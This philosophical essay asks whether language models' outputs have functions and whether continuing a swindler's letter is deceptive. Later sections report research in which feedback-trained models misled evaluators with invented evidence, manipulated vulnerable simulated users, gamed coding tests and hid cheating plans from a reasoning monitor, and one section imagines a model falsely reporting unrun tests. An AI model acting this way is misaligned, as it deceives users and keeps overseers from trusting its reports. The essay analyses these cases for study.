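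Whole models generally fail it too. The weights at step 1,000 and the weights at step 2,000 never exist together, so they can't compete for anything. Separate training runs are like rocks on a beach, since the loss in one has no effect on the loss in another. (A lab that halted weak runs to free processors for strong ones might have a population in Garson's sense.)

The parts of a model are better candidates. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) suggests that the random starting weights supply the variation, and gradient descent strengthens useful patterns and weakens others. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, observed something like this in small networks that learned to add on a clock face. If the clock has 59 hours, 40 + 30 is 11. Such a network represents the numbers as points around several circles, each with the numbers in a different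 order. For 59 numbers there are 29 possible circles. All are faintly present in the random starting weights, but only three to five survive training.

More circles survived when the network had more dimensions in which to represent each number, which suggests that the circles compete for room. Circles survived more often if they started out strong (a correlation of 0.85) or shrank least in the first few steps. The circles also depend on one another. Ding and colleagues found that the network couldn't do the task with one circle alone, but with three its loss was close to zero.

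Ding and colleagues don't discuss proper functions, but the circles come close to passing Garson's test. They are all of one type, and they share limited room. Garson counts cooperation as well as competition, so it doesn't matter that the circles need one another. It is less clear that a circle survives because of something it does. Starting out strong doesn't show this, because it is only a chance head start. A circle's early growth is better evidence, since it depends partly on how much the circle helps to lower the loss.

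These networks are tiny, and extending conclusions about them to language models is a big step. Roloff considers whether the brain's reward system could give habits functions in the way Garson describes. The hardest part, both there and for language models, seems to be showing that there is a clearly bounded population.

If parts of a language model have functions, the matching view might not need the whole model to have one. A chameleon's skin colour gets its function from the pigment mechanism, not from the whole animal. But the model's parts might have only small functions, such as supplying closing brackets, and no general function of fitting a text to its prompt.

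### A function passed down from the training program

A model could also get its function from the training program, as the chameleon's skin colour gets its function from the mechanism that produced it. The colour didn't have to be selected over other colours to have that function.

Engineers reuse training programs whose models predict well and abandon those whose models do worse. A training program is therefore a copy of programs that engineers chose over actual alternatives. It has the relational function of producing weights that suit the text someone supplies. On a particular run, that text is the adaptor and the model is the adapted device.

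Under Roloff's serial condition, the model has a derived function only if the training program achieves something further by means of the model. The program meets this condition if engineers kept such programs because their models could predict text that wasn't in the training data. Producing the model is then a step toward predicting new text, and the model derives that function from the program. This function is also relational, because what the model should predict depends on the prompt.

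| Producer | Adaptor | Product | What the product is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training program | The training text | A model with particular weights | Predicting what follows new prompts |
| Model | The prompt | Probabilities for the next token | Depends on whether the model has a function beyond prediction |

Millikan allows such nesting "to any degree". On her account, for example, the mechanisms that form concepts produce devices with their own relational functions, and these devices help produce others, such as beliefs.

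On this approach, gradient descent needn't be a form of selection, just as the pigment mechanism needn't try out several colours and keep the best. Roloff notes that adapted devices don't have to undergo selection themselves, so there is no population to identify. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar position from other theories of representation. They are more confident that training involves something like learning than that it involves the relevant kind of selection, but they think learning may be enough. They say next-token prediction is plainly the model's "proximate", or most immediate, function. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, cite a later version of that paper to support the stronger claim that training is itself a form of selection through learning.

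*Teleosemantics & Swampman* includes people in this history, since a gradient-descent algorithm optimised the language model, a human optimised the algorithm, and evolution optimised the human. But a model can get a function from training without anyone having a purpose for that particular model. The model from the accidental training run still has the function of predicting text, because a program with the right history produced it in the usual way. The model with lucky random weights gets no function from training, whatever its engineers wanted.

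Millikan's rule about generality can answer the objection that engineers also use gradient descent for many other things, such as finding tumours in scans. In the most general terms, training programs produce weights that lower whatever loss someone specifies, on data like the data supplied. The choice of loss is then part of what the program has to adapt to. In pretraining, the loss measures how well the model predicts text, so the model's function is the same as before.

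This approach requires less of pretraining than the others. It doesn't need competing models or a population of their parts, and it covers the original model as well as its copies. It requires the training program to have a function, but people have copied some training programs and discarded others because of their results, much as they have with other tools.

### The adding machine with a chart

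A model could have the general function of predicting text without having a general way of doing it. In a footnote, Millikan makes an exception for an adding machine that finds every sum in a huge chart. She argues that no general principle explains why it gets the sums right, so there is no correct relational description of how it adds. A chart for numbers from 0 to 999 would have a million entries, but the machine would still have no answer for 1,000 + 1. The entry for 59 + 79 would be correct only because someone had put 138 there, and it would have no connection with the entry for 60 + 79.

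A language model can't be a complete chart of this kind. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible prompts of just ten tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to store. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that passes for intelligent by looking up its replies in an enormous table. Beckmann and Queloz argue that recent research on what happens inside language models makes it increasingly hard to defend the view that they work like Blockhead.

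There are many possibilities between a complete chart and a general rule, and researchers have looked for them in arithmetic, where the rule is known. Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* found that a model added two-digit numbers using learned shortcuts and "lookup table" features instead of a standard algorithm. One feature becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers that end in 5. This feature can help produce the 5 in 36 + 59 = 95, but the model needs something else, such as a rough estimate of the total, to get the 9.

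Such a feature covers many more sums than an entry in Millikan's chart. A full chart for two-digit numbers would need 8,100 entries, one for each ordered pair, while a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9, in either order, applies to 162 of those pairs. A device can also look some things up and still add by a general method. The method children learn at school, for example, relies on a small memorised table of sums such as 6 + 9.

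*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes models' arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics", a collection of rough rules spread over many neurons. For example, the paper classifies one neuron partly by its link to results from 4 to 6, and the numbers this neuron promotes most include "5", "05" and "005". No such neuron adds by itself, but a set of them can make the right answer the most likely one.

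A collection of rough rules may fail outside the range in which it developed. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, after further training on arithmetic. The final digits of the two numbers being added could be read from the model's internal activity, but the final digit of their sum was nearly absent. Even when these internal representations improved, accuracy collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in training. The paper notes that longer numbers test both representing the numerals and adding them, so the failure may not lie entirely in the adding. A change of format can also cause failures. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a part of a model that handled simple arithmetic prompts failed on word problems and code.

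Other results point toward more general methods. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) used a classifier to look for the correct digit in a model's internal activity at several stages of training. It concludes that the need to predict text can organise this activity into something that functionally resembles a computation procedure. The clock-face networks are a stronger example, because their circles form a method that works for all the numbers on the clock.

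Millikan's rule that a function extends only as far as the explanation of past successes suggests how to treat the mixed cases. If a model's successes with short sums depend on rules that work only for short numbers, its arithmetic mechanism has the function of adding short numbers, and that function doesn't cover a twelve-digit sum. But if the model gets the twelve-digit sum wrong where human writers usually get it right, the model as a whole still fails at its broader function of predicting text.

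### Matching and playback

Language models also memorise fragments of their training text word for word, according to several studies that Beckmann and Queloz cite. Beckmann and Queloz also describe more general mechanisms, such as a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to many descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in different languages, and to pictures of it. They conclude that both kinds of mechanism exist in the same model.

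The same training program can also produce something like the chart first and something like a real adding machine later. This happens in grokking, where a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then quite suddenly becomes accurate on new ones, typically as its internal workings become simpler.

When a model recites a famous poem or a standard software licence, its output is closer to playback than to matching. It fits the prompt, but only because that continuation followed that opening in the training text. The matching view has little to say about what such an output is for, and the copying view has more. Suppose the swindler's letter had circulated for years because it brought in money, and the model reproduced the second half word for word. That half would be a copy of a text that had spread by cheating people, so it could have cheating people as a direct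 function. (If the model had learned the letter from websites that posted it as a warning, its function would be harder to settle.)

New chess games are at the other end. Karvonen's experiment with an altered board suggests that the model tracked the position rather than replaying stored games. Ordinary sums fall in between, because the model's rules for them are general but may cover only a limited range.

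Someone could test the letter in a similar way by changing the dead cousin to an aunt and the dollars to pounds, then checking whether the continuation changes too. If the continuation includes a fee in pounds to release the aunt's money, the model is fitting its text to this prompt. If it goes back to the cousin and the dollars, the model is reproducing stored text. Many continuations will probably contain some of each, with "strictly confidential" coming from memory and the aunt coming from the prompt.

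## Whether the text is for anything beyond matching

If pretraining gives a model the function of predicting text, the model's half of the swindler's letter can succeed or fail as a continuation of the first half. But by the serial condition, the letter has a derived function only if the model has some further function that it performs by means of its text. A pretrained model may have no such function, like an adding machine whose only job is to produce correct sums and whose answers therefore aren't for anything.

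### What matching did for the model

A chameleon's colour is for hiding because matching the branch kept a hawk from noticing the chameleon, which then survived to have offspring with the same pigment mechanism.

The sequence in pretraining is shorter. The training program scores the model's prediction, adjusts the weights and discards the prediction. Nothing in this sequence corresponds to the hawk, because no reader responds to the model's own text and that text has no effect on the weights.

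A low loss just means that the forecast was good, so it isn't a further effect of the kind the serial condition requires.

On this reading, a pretrained model can have a matching function while its outputs have no derived function. Continuing the swindler's letter with a recipe for soup would be a mistake, while continuing it with a demand for a fee would fulfil the model's matching function. But the demand itself would not have the function of getting money, or any other function.

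### Keeping the weights as they are

A defender of derived functions could reply that good forecasts do have a further effect, which is to keep the weights in being. There is some mathematics behind this. The model gives every token a score before it converts the scores into probabilities. Take the weather reports that continue with "dry" 70% of the time and "wet" the rest of the time, and let q be the probability that the model gives to "dry". When the record has "dry", the slope of the loss with respect to the score for "dry" is q − 1. When the record has "wet", the slope is q. The average is:

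average slope = 0.7(q − 1) + 0.3q = q − 0.7

If q is 0.9, the average slope is 0.2, so training lowers the score. If q is 0.7, the average slope is zero. So on average, training doesn't change the weights when the forecasts match the frequencies in human text.

Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, discusses a similar case from Garson. An octopus has one nerve connection that makes it attack crabs and another that makes it retreat. A crab fights back, and the pain weakens the connection for attacking. On Garson's theory, the connection that lasts has the function of making the octopus retreat from crabs, since that is why it lasted. It would be odd to add that the octopus retreats in order to preserve the connection. The connection's function explains its survival, and the same seems true of the weights.

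A thing can also persist without persistence being its purpose. In an example of Millikan's that Roloff recounts, the Earth's position and velocity last year brought about the same position and velocity this year, but its orbit isn't for keeping itself going.

Even if preserving the weights were a function of the forecasts, the letter wouldn't inherit that function. When the model writes the letter, its weights are fixed and no program is calculating a loss, so the letter does nothing to preserve the weights.

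### What earlier models' text did for their makers

A better reply appeals to labs' choices across models rather than to a single training run. Labs read what their models write, abandon some designs and training methods, and reuse others. If they reused a method because the text of earlier pretrained models was useful to people, that usefulness helps explain why the present model exists. Being useful to readers would then be a further function of the model, which it would perform through its text.

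Something like this happened with OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), which people used in its purely pretrained form before companies sold chatbots. Grindrod points out that it beat the previous best results on a range of language tasks, even those of models with extra training. That gave labs a reason to build more models in the same way.

The reply is weaker for a model that a lab pretrains only to turn it into an assistant. The lab may judge its pretraining method by the loss or by how well the finished assistant writes. In the second case, readers' responses help explain why the lab keeps the method, but those readers are responding to the assistant's text. The text that the pretrained model writes before it becomes an assistant does not help explain why the lab keeps the method.

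The function would also be very general, something like supplying text that is useful to whoever asked. A fraudster and a researcher want different things from the same letter, and only their purposes can make the function more specific. Presumably no lab kept its methods because the models' letters were used to defraud pensioners, so this history doesn't support the claim that the letter is for cheating people.

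### Tracking the world in order to predict

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, next-token prediction, from any "ultimate" functions it performs through prediction, such as describing the world correctly. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue that pretraining alone can sometimes supply an ultimate function, at least in narrow domains. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on written records of the board game Othello. It developed an internal record of the board, which helps it predict legal moves, and the rules of the game, not the notation, determine which moves are legal. In a 2026 restatement, they call this argument more tentative than their argument from later training.

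The evidence that such models keep track of the board is good, but this tracking doesn't give the text a derived function. A derived function has to be something the maker achieves by means of the product, whereas the model tracks the board first and uses the result to make its forecast. Similarly, a cook tastes the soup to decide how much salt to add, but the salt isn't for tasting the soup. Coelho Mollo and Millière are mainly concerned with whether internal states and outputs are about the world, and they could be right about that even if a pretrained model's outputs have no further purpose.

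It is also hard to show that a model is tracking the world rather than patterns in text, because the two are so similar. Williams suggests using cases where they differ. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with its capital, Canberra, and the same may be true of Nigeria and Lagos. An experimenter could alter a model's internal activity to match either the real capitals or the most common word pairs more closely, and see which change improves its predictions.

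Williams describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) that comes close to this. They found directions in two models' internal activity that corresponded to latitude and longitude, then shifted the activity for a city away from the city's real location. The models became much worse at naming the country the city is in. But Chen and colleagues scored the answers by whether they were true, and Williams argues that for models without feedback training, the right measure is how probable the answers are as continuations. The experiment also didn't compare the effect of location with the effect of word patterns.

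Coelho Mollo and Millière also appeal to examples within a prompt. In an experiment they cite, the prompt pairs colour words with numerical codes for the colours, and the model has to supply the code for a new word such as "cyan". Whether it succeeds depends on what colour cyan is.

On the matching view, this doesn't require a new function. The prompt is the adaptor, and a correct code is the right output only because it matches a list of correct codes. If the list had given every colour the code of its opposite, the matching output would have been the wrong code for cyan. The model's weights also don't change while it reads the examples, so there are no changes that could survive by leading to correct answers.

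### When a response to the text changes the weights

A lab that wants to turn a pretrained model into an assistant often begins with instruction tuning. It collects prompts, pairs each one with a good response, and trains the model to predict those responses. This can change the model's behaviour a great deal, but the training has the same form as pretraining. The program compares the model's predictions with existing text, and nobody responds to anything the model writes. By the serial condition, instruction tuning gives the outputs no further function.

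Feedback training is different. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. The lab uses their choices to train a second network, called a reward model, which gives each response a score. The usual formula is:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is 1 higher, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is about 73%. If it is 2 higher, the chance is about 88%. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model's weights. In a simplified form, the two kinds of training compare as follows:

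pretraining: change in weights = η × slope of log p(recorded text)

feedback training: change in weights = η × (score − average score) × slope of log p(the model's own text)

As before, η is the learning rate. The slope shows which way to change the weights to make the text more probable. Suppose the model writes two answers to a question, which score 0.9 and 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the first answer gets a factor of +0.3 and the second −0.3. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

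These answers are actual competitors, and their effects on whatever scores them determine which kind the model will write more of. That is closer to the selection Millikan requires than anything in pretraining. (Some methods do without a reward model and directly raise the probability of the responses that people preferred. If another model wrote those responses, nobody has reacted to this model's own text, and the case is closer to instruction tuning.)

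There is therefore a good case that a feedback-trained model has the further function of getting a certain response from a rater or checker by producing text. Its answers would then be for getting that response.

Two models can differ in this way even if their weights are identical. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has only been through pretraining but happens to have exactly the same weights as a model trained with feedback. They conclude that if feedback is what connects an internal state of the second model to the world, the same state in the first model would lack that connection. The same reasoning applies to functions. Both models could write the same polite answer, but only the second model's answer would have the function of satisfying a rater.

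### Truth, belief and approval

It is less clear how to describe the response that the text is for. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a simplified example in which raters rank answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain. Training then strengthens the internal states that help the model give true answers, and it does so because those states carry information about the world. Williams takes a similar view. In this kind of training, a false answer ranks lower because it is false, so producing true answers is more than an accidental side effect.

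*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disagrees. It concludes that the internal features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that later training redirects those features toward what people believe, as expressed in texts and ratings.

Williams takes an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea that helps show why belief might matter more than truth. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. The habit lasted because those things were usually flies, and a frog that swallowed something else got no meal from it. With human raters, however, a false answer gets as much reward as a true one if the rater believes it, and a true answer gets less if she rejects it. Her belief explains the reward in every case, whereas the truth explains it only when she is right. Belief therefore seems the better description for ratings by people.

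Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, makes a more general objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière. (The journal issue is dated 2023, but the article appeared in 2026.) A frog that misjudges flies goes hungry, so the animal that judges also suffers the consequences of its mistakes. In feedback training, the rater compares an answer with her own beliefs, but the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the training selects for adequate language and that the model only borrows its connection with the world from the raters.

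Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of words soon changes, because "outside" now means a place where they would die. The model keeps generating advice to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

A thing can have a function even when the standard comes from somebody else. Suppose people breed only the dogs that point at hidden birds. The breeders want the birds, but the dogs' pointing is still for showing where birds are. A dog that points at an empty bush fails at this, much as the model on Mars fails when it gives advice that suits only Earth.

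The breeders, however, can check the bush. If they judged the dogs only by posture, they would be selecting for good posture, whether or not anything was in the bush. Cojocariu's objection is therefore strongest when raters can't check an answer and have to judge it by how it reads. It is weaker when a program compares the answer to a sum with the known result, since the reward then doesn't depend on how convincing the answer is. When a program runs a few tests on some code, the objection's strength is somewhere in between, because bad code can pass the tests.

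### What evaluators have rewarded

Feedback training can make a model's answers more convincing to people who have little time to check them, without making the answers more correct. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. After feedback training, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted their wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 for the programs. Some of the trained models' answers cited invented or selectively chosen evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests that people tried.

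Training increased how often the evaluator accepted the models' answers, but not how often the answers were correct. Correctness should have increased too if training had selected for it, so the best general description of the answers' function is getting the evaluator to accept them. This doesn't mean their function is to mislead anyone, since a correct answer that the evaluator accepts has performed the same function. Particular features of the answers may have a more specific history. If the models came to invent evidence because it got wrong answers accepted, then producing false beliefs helps explain why they do it.

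The response a text has the function of producing can also vary with the reader. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. In Millikan's terms, the user's character, as shown in the conversation, is an adaptor. The model has the relational function of producing whatever wins approval from this user, and for a few users that is manipulation.

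Automatic checks have similar weaknesses. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model trained to write code that passes tests. The model sometimes found ways to pass without solving the problem, such as making the program stop early and report success. It wrote out its reasoning before acting, and a second model that read this reasoning could often spot the plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised the first model for such plans, it eventually learned to keep them out of its written reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. Because the penalty depended on what the second model could detect, the training selected for reasoning in which it detected nothing.

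### How much feedback training matters

Grindrod thinks it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure made the difference between a model whose states are about the world and one whose states aren't. Pretraining made language models impressive, and people only ask whether the models mean anything because they are impressive. The same doubt could apply to functions, since it may seem strange that a short period of feedback could give a model's text a purpose that years of human writing and an enormous training run had not.

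Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how good a system's outputs are and whether they have meaning are separate questions. Many simple organisms have internal states that are about something, while a complicated system might produce impressive results without any such states. The separation seems even clearer for functions, since a bee's dance has a purpose but a more intricate snowflake does not. Whether generated text has a function depends on whether one of its effects helped to explain why the model now writes as it does, and a short history can supply such an effect.

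Further training has also become more and more central to what models can do, as Coelho Mollo and Millière observe in their 2026 restatement. In a well-known early case, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had further trained a pretrained model using automatic checks, mainly of whether its final answers were right. The model's score on a set of difficult competition maths problems, with one attempt at each, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Whatever one thinks of Grindrod's argument about meaning, the premise that feedback contributes little to performance doesn't fit such models.

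Feedback can greatly change how a model does some tasks and leave its other behaviour unchanged. Feedback on its replies to questions, for example, may do little to change how it writes in other situations.

Roloff's third condition would limit how far the new functions extend. Under it, a text has a derived function only if the model produced it in roughly the way that explains the model's past successes. Suppose raters have scored thousands of a model's replies to questions but never a continuation of an unfinished letter. Someone then gives the model the swindler's half-letter with no question or instruction, and the model continues it. The ability that won the raters' approval may have had little to do with the result. In that case, the model's half of the letter does not have the function of satisfying raters, though its replies to questions do.

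An engineer who still had the pretrained weights could look for evidence of this by calculating the letter's probability under the model before and after feedback training. If the two probabilities were nearly the same, feedback training would explain little about why the model wrote the letter.

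## Whether continuing a liar's text is itself deceptive

The first half of the letter is deceptive because the swindler wrote it to make a stranger believe in a dead relative and a fortune. The model then wrote the second half to fit it. If a text took on the function of whatever it fits, the model's half would also have the function of making strangers believe these things, and it would be deceptive even if the model intended nothing.

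Several philosophers have argued that deception doesn't require an intention, but it is much harder to show that a prompt passes its function on to the text that continues it.

### Deceiving without intending to

On the traditional definition, to deceive people is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. This leaves out most of the deception in nature. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the flashes that females of another genus use to attract mates, and then eat the males that arrive. The *Photuris* females surely have no intentions about what the males believe.

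Dropping the intention requirement would make the definition too broad, because honest mistakes also cause false beliefs. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys sometimes give alarm calls when there is no predator, which distracts dominant monkeys from food. A capuchin that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator gives the same call and misleads the group just as much, but it hasn't deceived anyone.

Many biologists separate the two by their costs and benefits, so that deception has to help the deceiver and harm the victim. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, reject this, since people also tell lies that help the hearer or hurt the liar. Someone who praises a friend's ugly scarf deceives the friend without doing any harm. They propose instead that something is deceptive if and only if:

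1. it has the function of causing misinformation, or of keeping someone from learning something;
2. it succeeds in doing so.

"Function" here has the historical sense Millikan gives it. The capuchin's mistaken call fails the first condition because such calls exist in the species mainly because they have warned of real predators. The second condition is there because deceiving someone requires that they fall for the trick. A fraudulent letter that convinces no one is only an attempt to deceive, though its function is still to mislead.

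The philosopher Vladimir Krstić has applied the same idea to people. In *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024), Krstić argues that human behaviour is deceptive if and only if its function is to mislead. A later paper, *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception* (2025), gives the example of someone who lies about a money-making scheme to get another person to invest. Misleading the investor is the function of the lie, and the money is its result. (Krstić counts only a thing's nearest effect as its function, so that a heart is for beating and the circulation of blood is a result. Millikan would say that the lie has both functions. Both accounts make it deceptive.)

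Krstić also describes people who deceive without knowing it. Women in Renaissance Venice used belladonna extract to widen their pupils, because wide pupils looked beautiful. Modern research suggests wide pupils look attractive because pupils widen with sexual interest. If so, the extract worked by giving a false impression of sexual interest, although the women only wanted to look pretty.

An honest user of a language model could also end up using deceptive text. Suppose a shop owner has a model write fifty advertisements, tries them all, and keeps using the one that sells the most. It sells because buyers misread the discount, but the owner looks only at the sales figures. The advertisement stays in use because it misleads people, so on a functional account it is deceptive, whatever the owner intended.

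### Why a human lie qualifies

Artiga and Paternotte's example of a human lie is Bill Clinton's statement "I did not have sexual relations with that woman." Clinton's intention gave the statement its function, which was to produce a false belief in the audience. A lie can therefore be deceptive the first time anyone tells it.

On a theory like Millikan's, the new lie can have a derived function from the liar's intention, just as the coat-hanger hook has one from its maker's. Artiga and Paternotte report that another philosopher, Smith, follows Millikan in requiring an item with a function to be a reproduction of an earlier one, and concludes that an intention someone forms only once can't supply a function. But that requirement applies to direct functions, not derived ones.

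In a later paper, *Deception as Mimicry* (2023), Artiga and Paternotte connect lies with animal mimicry. A trait deceptively mimics an original if it has the function of producing a false representation in an observer, the same one the original would produce, by being a partial copy of the original. A stick insect, for example, makes a bird represent a twig where there is none. On this account, a lie mimics an honest statement.

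Deceptive mimicry doesn't require an actual original. One caterpillar scares off predators by looking like a snake, although it doesn't resemble any particular species. Artiga and Paternotte treat a newly invented lie in the same way, as a copy of what an honest speaker would say. The swindler's half of the letter is therefore a good example of deceptive mimicry, because it copies the manner of a lawyer announcing an inheritance, even if no lawyer ever wrote that letter.

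A liar's text is a mimic, but a model's continuation of it isn't automatically one too. A field guide may include a painting of a harmless snake whose coloured bands evolved to fool predators. The painting copies the bands exactly, but its function is to help people identify the snake.

### Leaves, otters and snakes

The function of a green leaf is photosynthesis. When a chameleon sits on the leaf and turns green, its skin doesn't take on that function, and nobody would call the skin defective for failing to make sugar. As the adaptor, the leaf determines what colour the skin should be, but the skin's function comes from the pigment mechanism, which has a history of hiding chameleons.

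The same holds if the adaptor has a similar function of its own. Suppose the green thing is a large insect that looks like a leaf. The insect's colour is for hiding the insect, while the chameleon's matching skin colour is for hiding the chameleon.

If the swindler's half-letter is the model's adaptor, it plays the same role as the leaf. It explains why the continuation should mention a fee rather than a chess move, but it doesn't follow that the continuation's function is to collect the fee.

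When a baby sea otter learns from its mother to eat sea urchins, its habit is for getting food, just as hers is. On Millikan's account, the habit gets that function from the baby's own learning mechanism, though copying does seem to pass on a purpose in cases like this.

We can separate the two sources by imagining that aquarium keepers train the mother to crack urchins against the glass because visitors enjoy watching. Her routine would then be partly for entertaining visitors. If her pup learned the routine from her, the pup's version would be for getting food but not for entertaining visitors, because the mechanism that produced it has no history of entertaining anyone.

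Mimicry is a harder test, because the copied feature does much the same thing for both animals. Some harmless snakes have coloured bands like those of the venomous coral snake, and the bands keep predators away from both. The harmless snakes' bands have this function because predators mistook banded ancestors for coral snakes and left them alone, not because the pattern has that function in coral snakes. If the bands had spread only because mates preferred them, their function would be to attract mates, however closely they resembled a coral snake's.

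Copying can also change a feature's function, so an honest feature can have a deceptive copy. A coral snake's bands warn of real venom, while the harmless snake's bands cause a predator to register venom that isn't there. In other cases of resemblance, both species' signals are fairly honest. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a bird that tries one learns to avoid both. Artiga and Paternotte say that such resemblance typically isn't deceptive, because its function is not to produce a false representation.

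These cases suggest a rule, though neither Millikan nor Artiga and Paternotte state it. Something made to fit or copy an original shares the original's purpose only if whatever made it has succeeded in the past through that same effect. The otter's learning mechanism has succeeded by getting food, and the lineage of harmless snakes has succeeded by frightening predators, but the chameleon's pigment mechanism has never succeeded through photosynthesis.

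No reader responds to a model's predictions during pretraining, so pretraining doesn't give the model a history of succeeding by misleading people. For the same reason, the model's half of the letter doesn't seem to be mimicry by Artiga and Paternotte's definition, which requires a function of affecting an observer's representations.

Even camouflage isn't always deceptive on Artiga and Paternotte's account. If a hawk already represents a branch as empty, a well-matched chameleon on it deceives the hawk by maintaining that false representation. If the hawk doesn't yet represent the branch as either empty or occupied, the chameleon only prevents it from learning that something is there. Their earlier definition counted this second case as deception too, but they now regard it as merely hiding the truth. So comparing language models to chameleons wouldn't by itself show that models deceive.

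### Four cases

Under this rule, a letter from a language model can still be deceptive, because a text can also get a function from the people who use the model or from the history of its wording. The table applies the functional account to four cases that differ in where the text's function might come from. In the first case, a researcher runs the model and doesn't want to fool anyone.

| Case | Function from the model | Function from the words | Function from people |
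|---|---|---|---|
| A pretrained model continues a swindler's letter | Not deceptive | The new letter as a whole isn't, though stock phrases in it may be | Not deceptive |
| A swindler prompts the model to write the letter | Not deceptive | Same as above | Deceptive |
| The model reproduces a stock scam script word for word | Not deceptive | Deceptive, if the script spread because it misled people | Depends on who wants the text and why |
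| A feedback-trained model misleads a rater | Deceptive, if misleading raters explains why it writes this way | Usually not deceptive | Not deceptive, if the lab wanted accurate answers |

Someone might object to the first verdict by saying that the model does more than fit words together. It may represent the swindler as a character who wants money and is prepared to lie for it. But an actor who plays Iago also represents a liar's aims and uses them to decide how to say the lines, without deceiving the person who plays Othello. Krstić makes a similar point about playing dead, which can have the function of misleading when a person faces a bear but not when the person is acting in a play.

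In the second case, the swindler wants the letter to mislead someone, and the letter is produced partly because of that purpose. The letter is deceptive, and the swindler is the deceiver. The model is more like a typist who takes down a fraudulent letter in a language they don't know.

In the third case, a text's functions can conflict. Suppose a teacher asks for an example of a scam, and the model reproduces a script that swindlers have copied for decades because it works. The text is meant to illustrate a scam for the lesson, but it also has the script's older function of misleading people. Similarly, a mousetrap in a museum is still for catching mice, even though the curator put it there to show visitors how people used to catch them.

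The model may have learned the script from a police website, which complicates the script's history. Police are more likely to post a script that has fooled many people, so its success at misleading helps to explain why their copy exists. Taken literally, Millikan's rough definition seems to imply that the police's copy is for misleading. This is less strange if the copy, like the mousetrap, has both an old function from the swindlers and a new one from the police. A defender who still finds it too strange could require that past successes led to new copies in the usual way, by bringing money to people who then used the script again.

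In the fourth case, a coding model reports that its code passed tests that the model never ran. The rater believes the report and gives it a high score. In Krstić's terms, the score is the result. But the score doesn't settle the report's function, because an accurate report can also earn a high score by informing the rater. The function depends on why this particular habit persisted. If earlier models, or earlier versions of this one, got higher scores for false test reports because raters believed them, then the habit's function is to mislead raters. The report is only an error if no rater ever rewarded such a report and the model produced it by mixing up two projects.

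The lab presumably wanted accurate answers, but that doesn't remove the function. If a guard dog learns to bark at nothing because its owner comes running with food, the barking has a function the owner never wanted.

### Experiments with false text

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) studied how pretrained models continue false text in *Overthinking the Truth*. They gave models such as GPT-J a series of classification examples, followed by a new case to classify. In some prompts the examples had wrong labels, such as "negative" for a positive film review. The wrong labels made the models' answers less accurate.

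The researchers then looked at what the models would have answered partway through their calculations. A language model processes its input in layers, and researchers can read a provisional answer from each one. In the early layers, correct and incorrect examples led to similar answers. After a certain layer, the answers that followed incorrect examples became steadily less accurate. They traced part of this effect to attention heads, components that carry information forward from earlier tokens. Some heads in the late layers copied the false labels, and disabling them reduced the effect.

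These heads help the model continue the pattern in the prompt by copying labels from earlier examples, whether or not those labels are correct. A model that copies a false label may therefore know the right answer without lying, just as a court interpreter who faithfully translates a witness's false statement may know it is false without lying to the court.

The experiment therefore supports the first verdict, that a pretrained model isn't deceptive when it continues a liar's text. It also fits Karvonen's finding that a chess model played worse after a series of random moves. But a wrong label on a film review is very different from a persuasive letter, and the experiment had no reader who might come to believe something false. It can show how a model produces false text, while the claim about function also depends on what training selected for.

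Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* describes a more recent experiment in which Yang and colleagues (2024) told models to respond to true and false statements either honestly or with a lie. In models capable of lying, the internal patterns for true and false statements swapped places in the final layers when the models were told to lie. When the researchers replaced these late patterns with the ones from honest answers, the models answered honestly.

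This experiment is most relevant to the second case, in which a user wants the falsehood. It suggests that a model can represent what is true while following an instruction to say the opposite. It doesn't show that the model has a function of misleading anyone, since the instruction already explains the lie. Thormann adds that it is unclear whether the states behind the lie respond to what a listener would come to believe. Similar methods for finding a model's representations of truth may also pick up something that only correlates with truth, such as what is socially acceptable to say.

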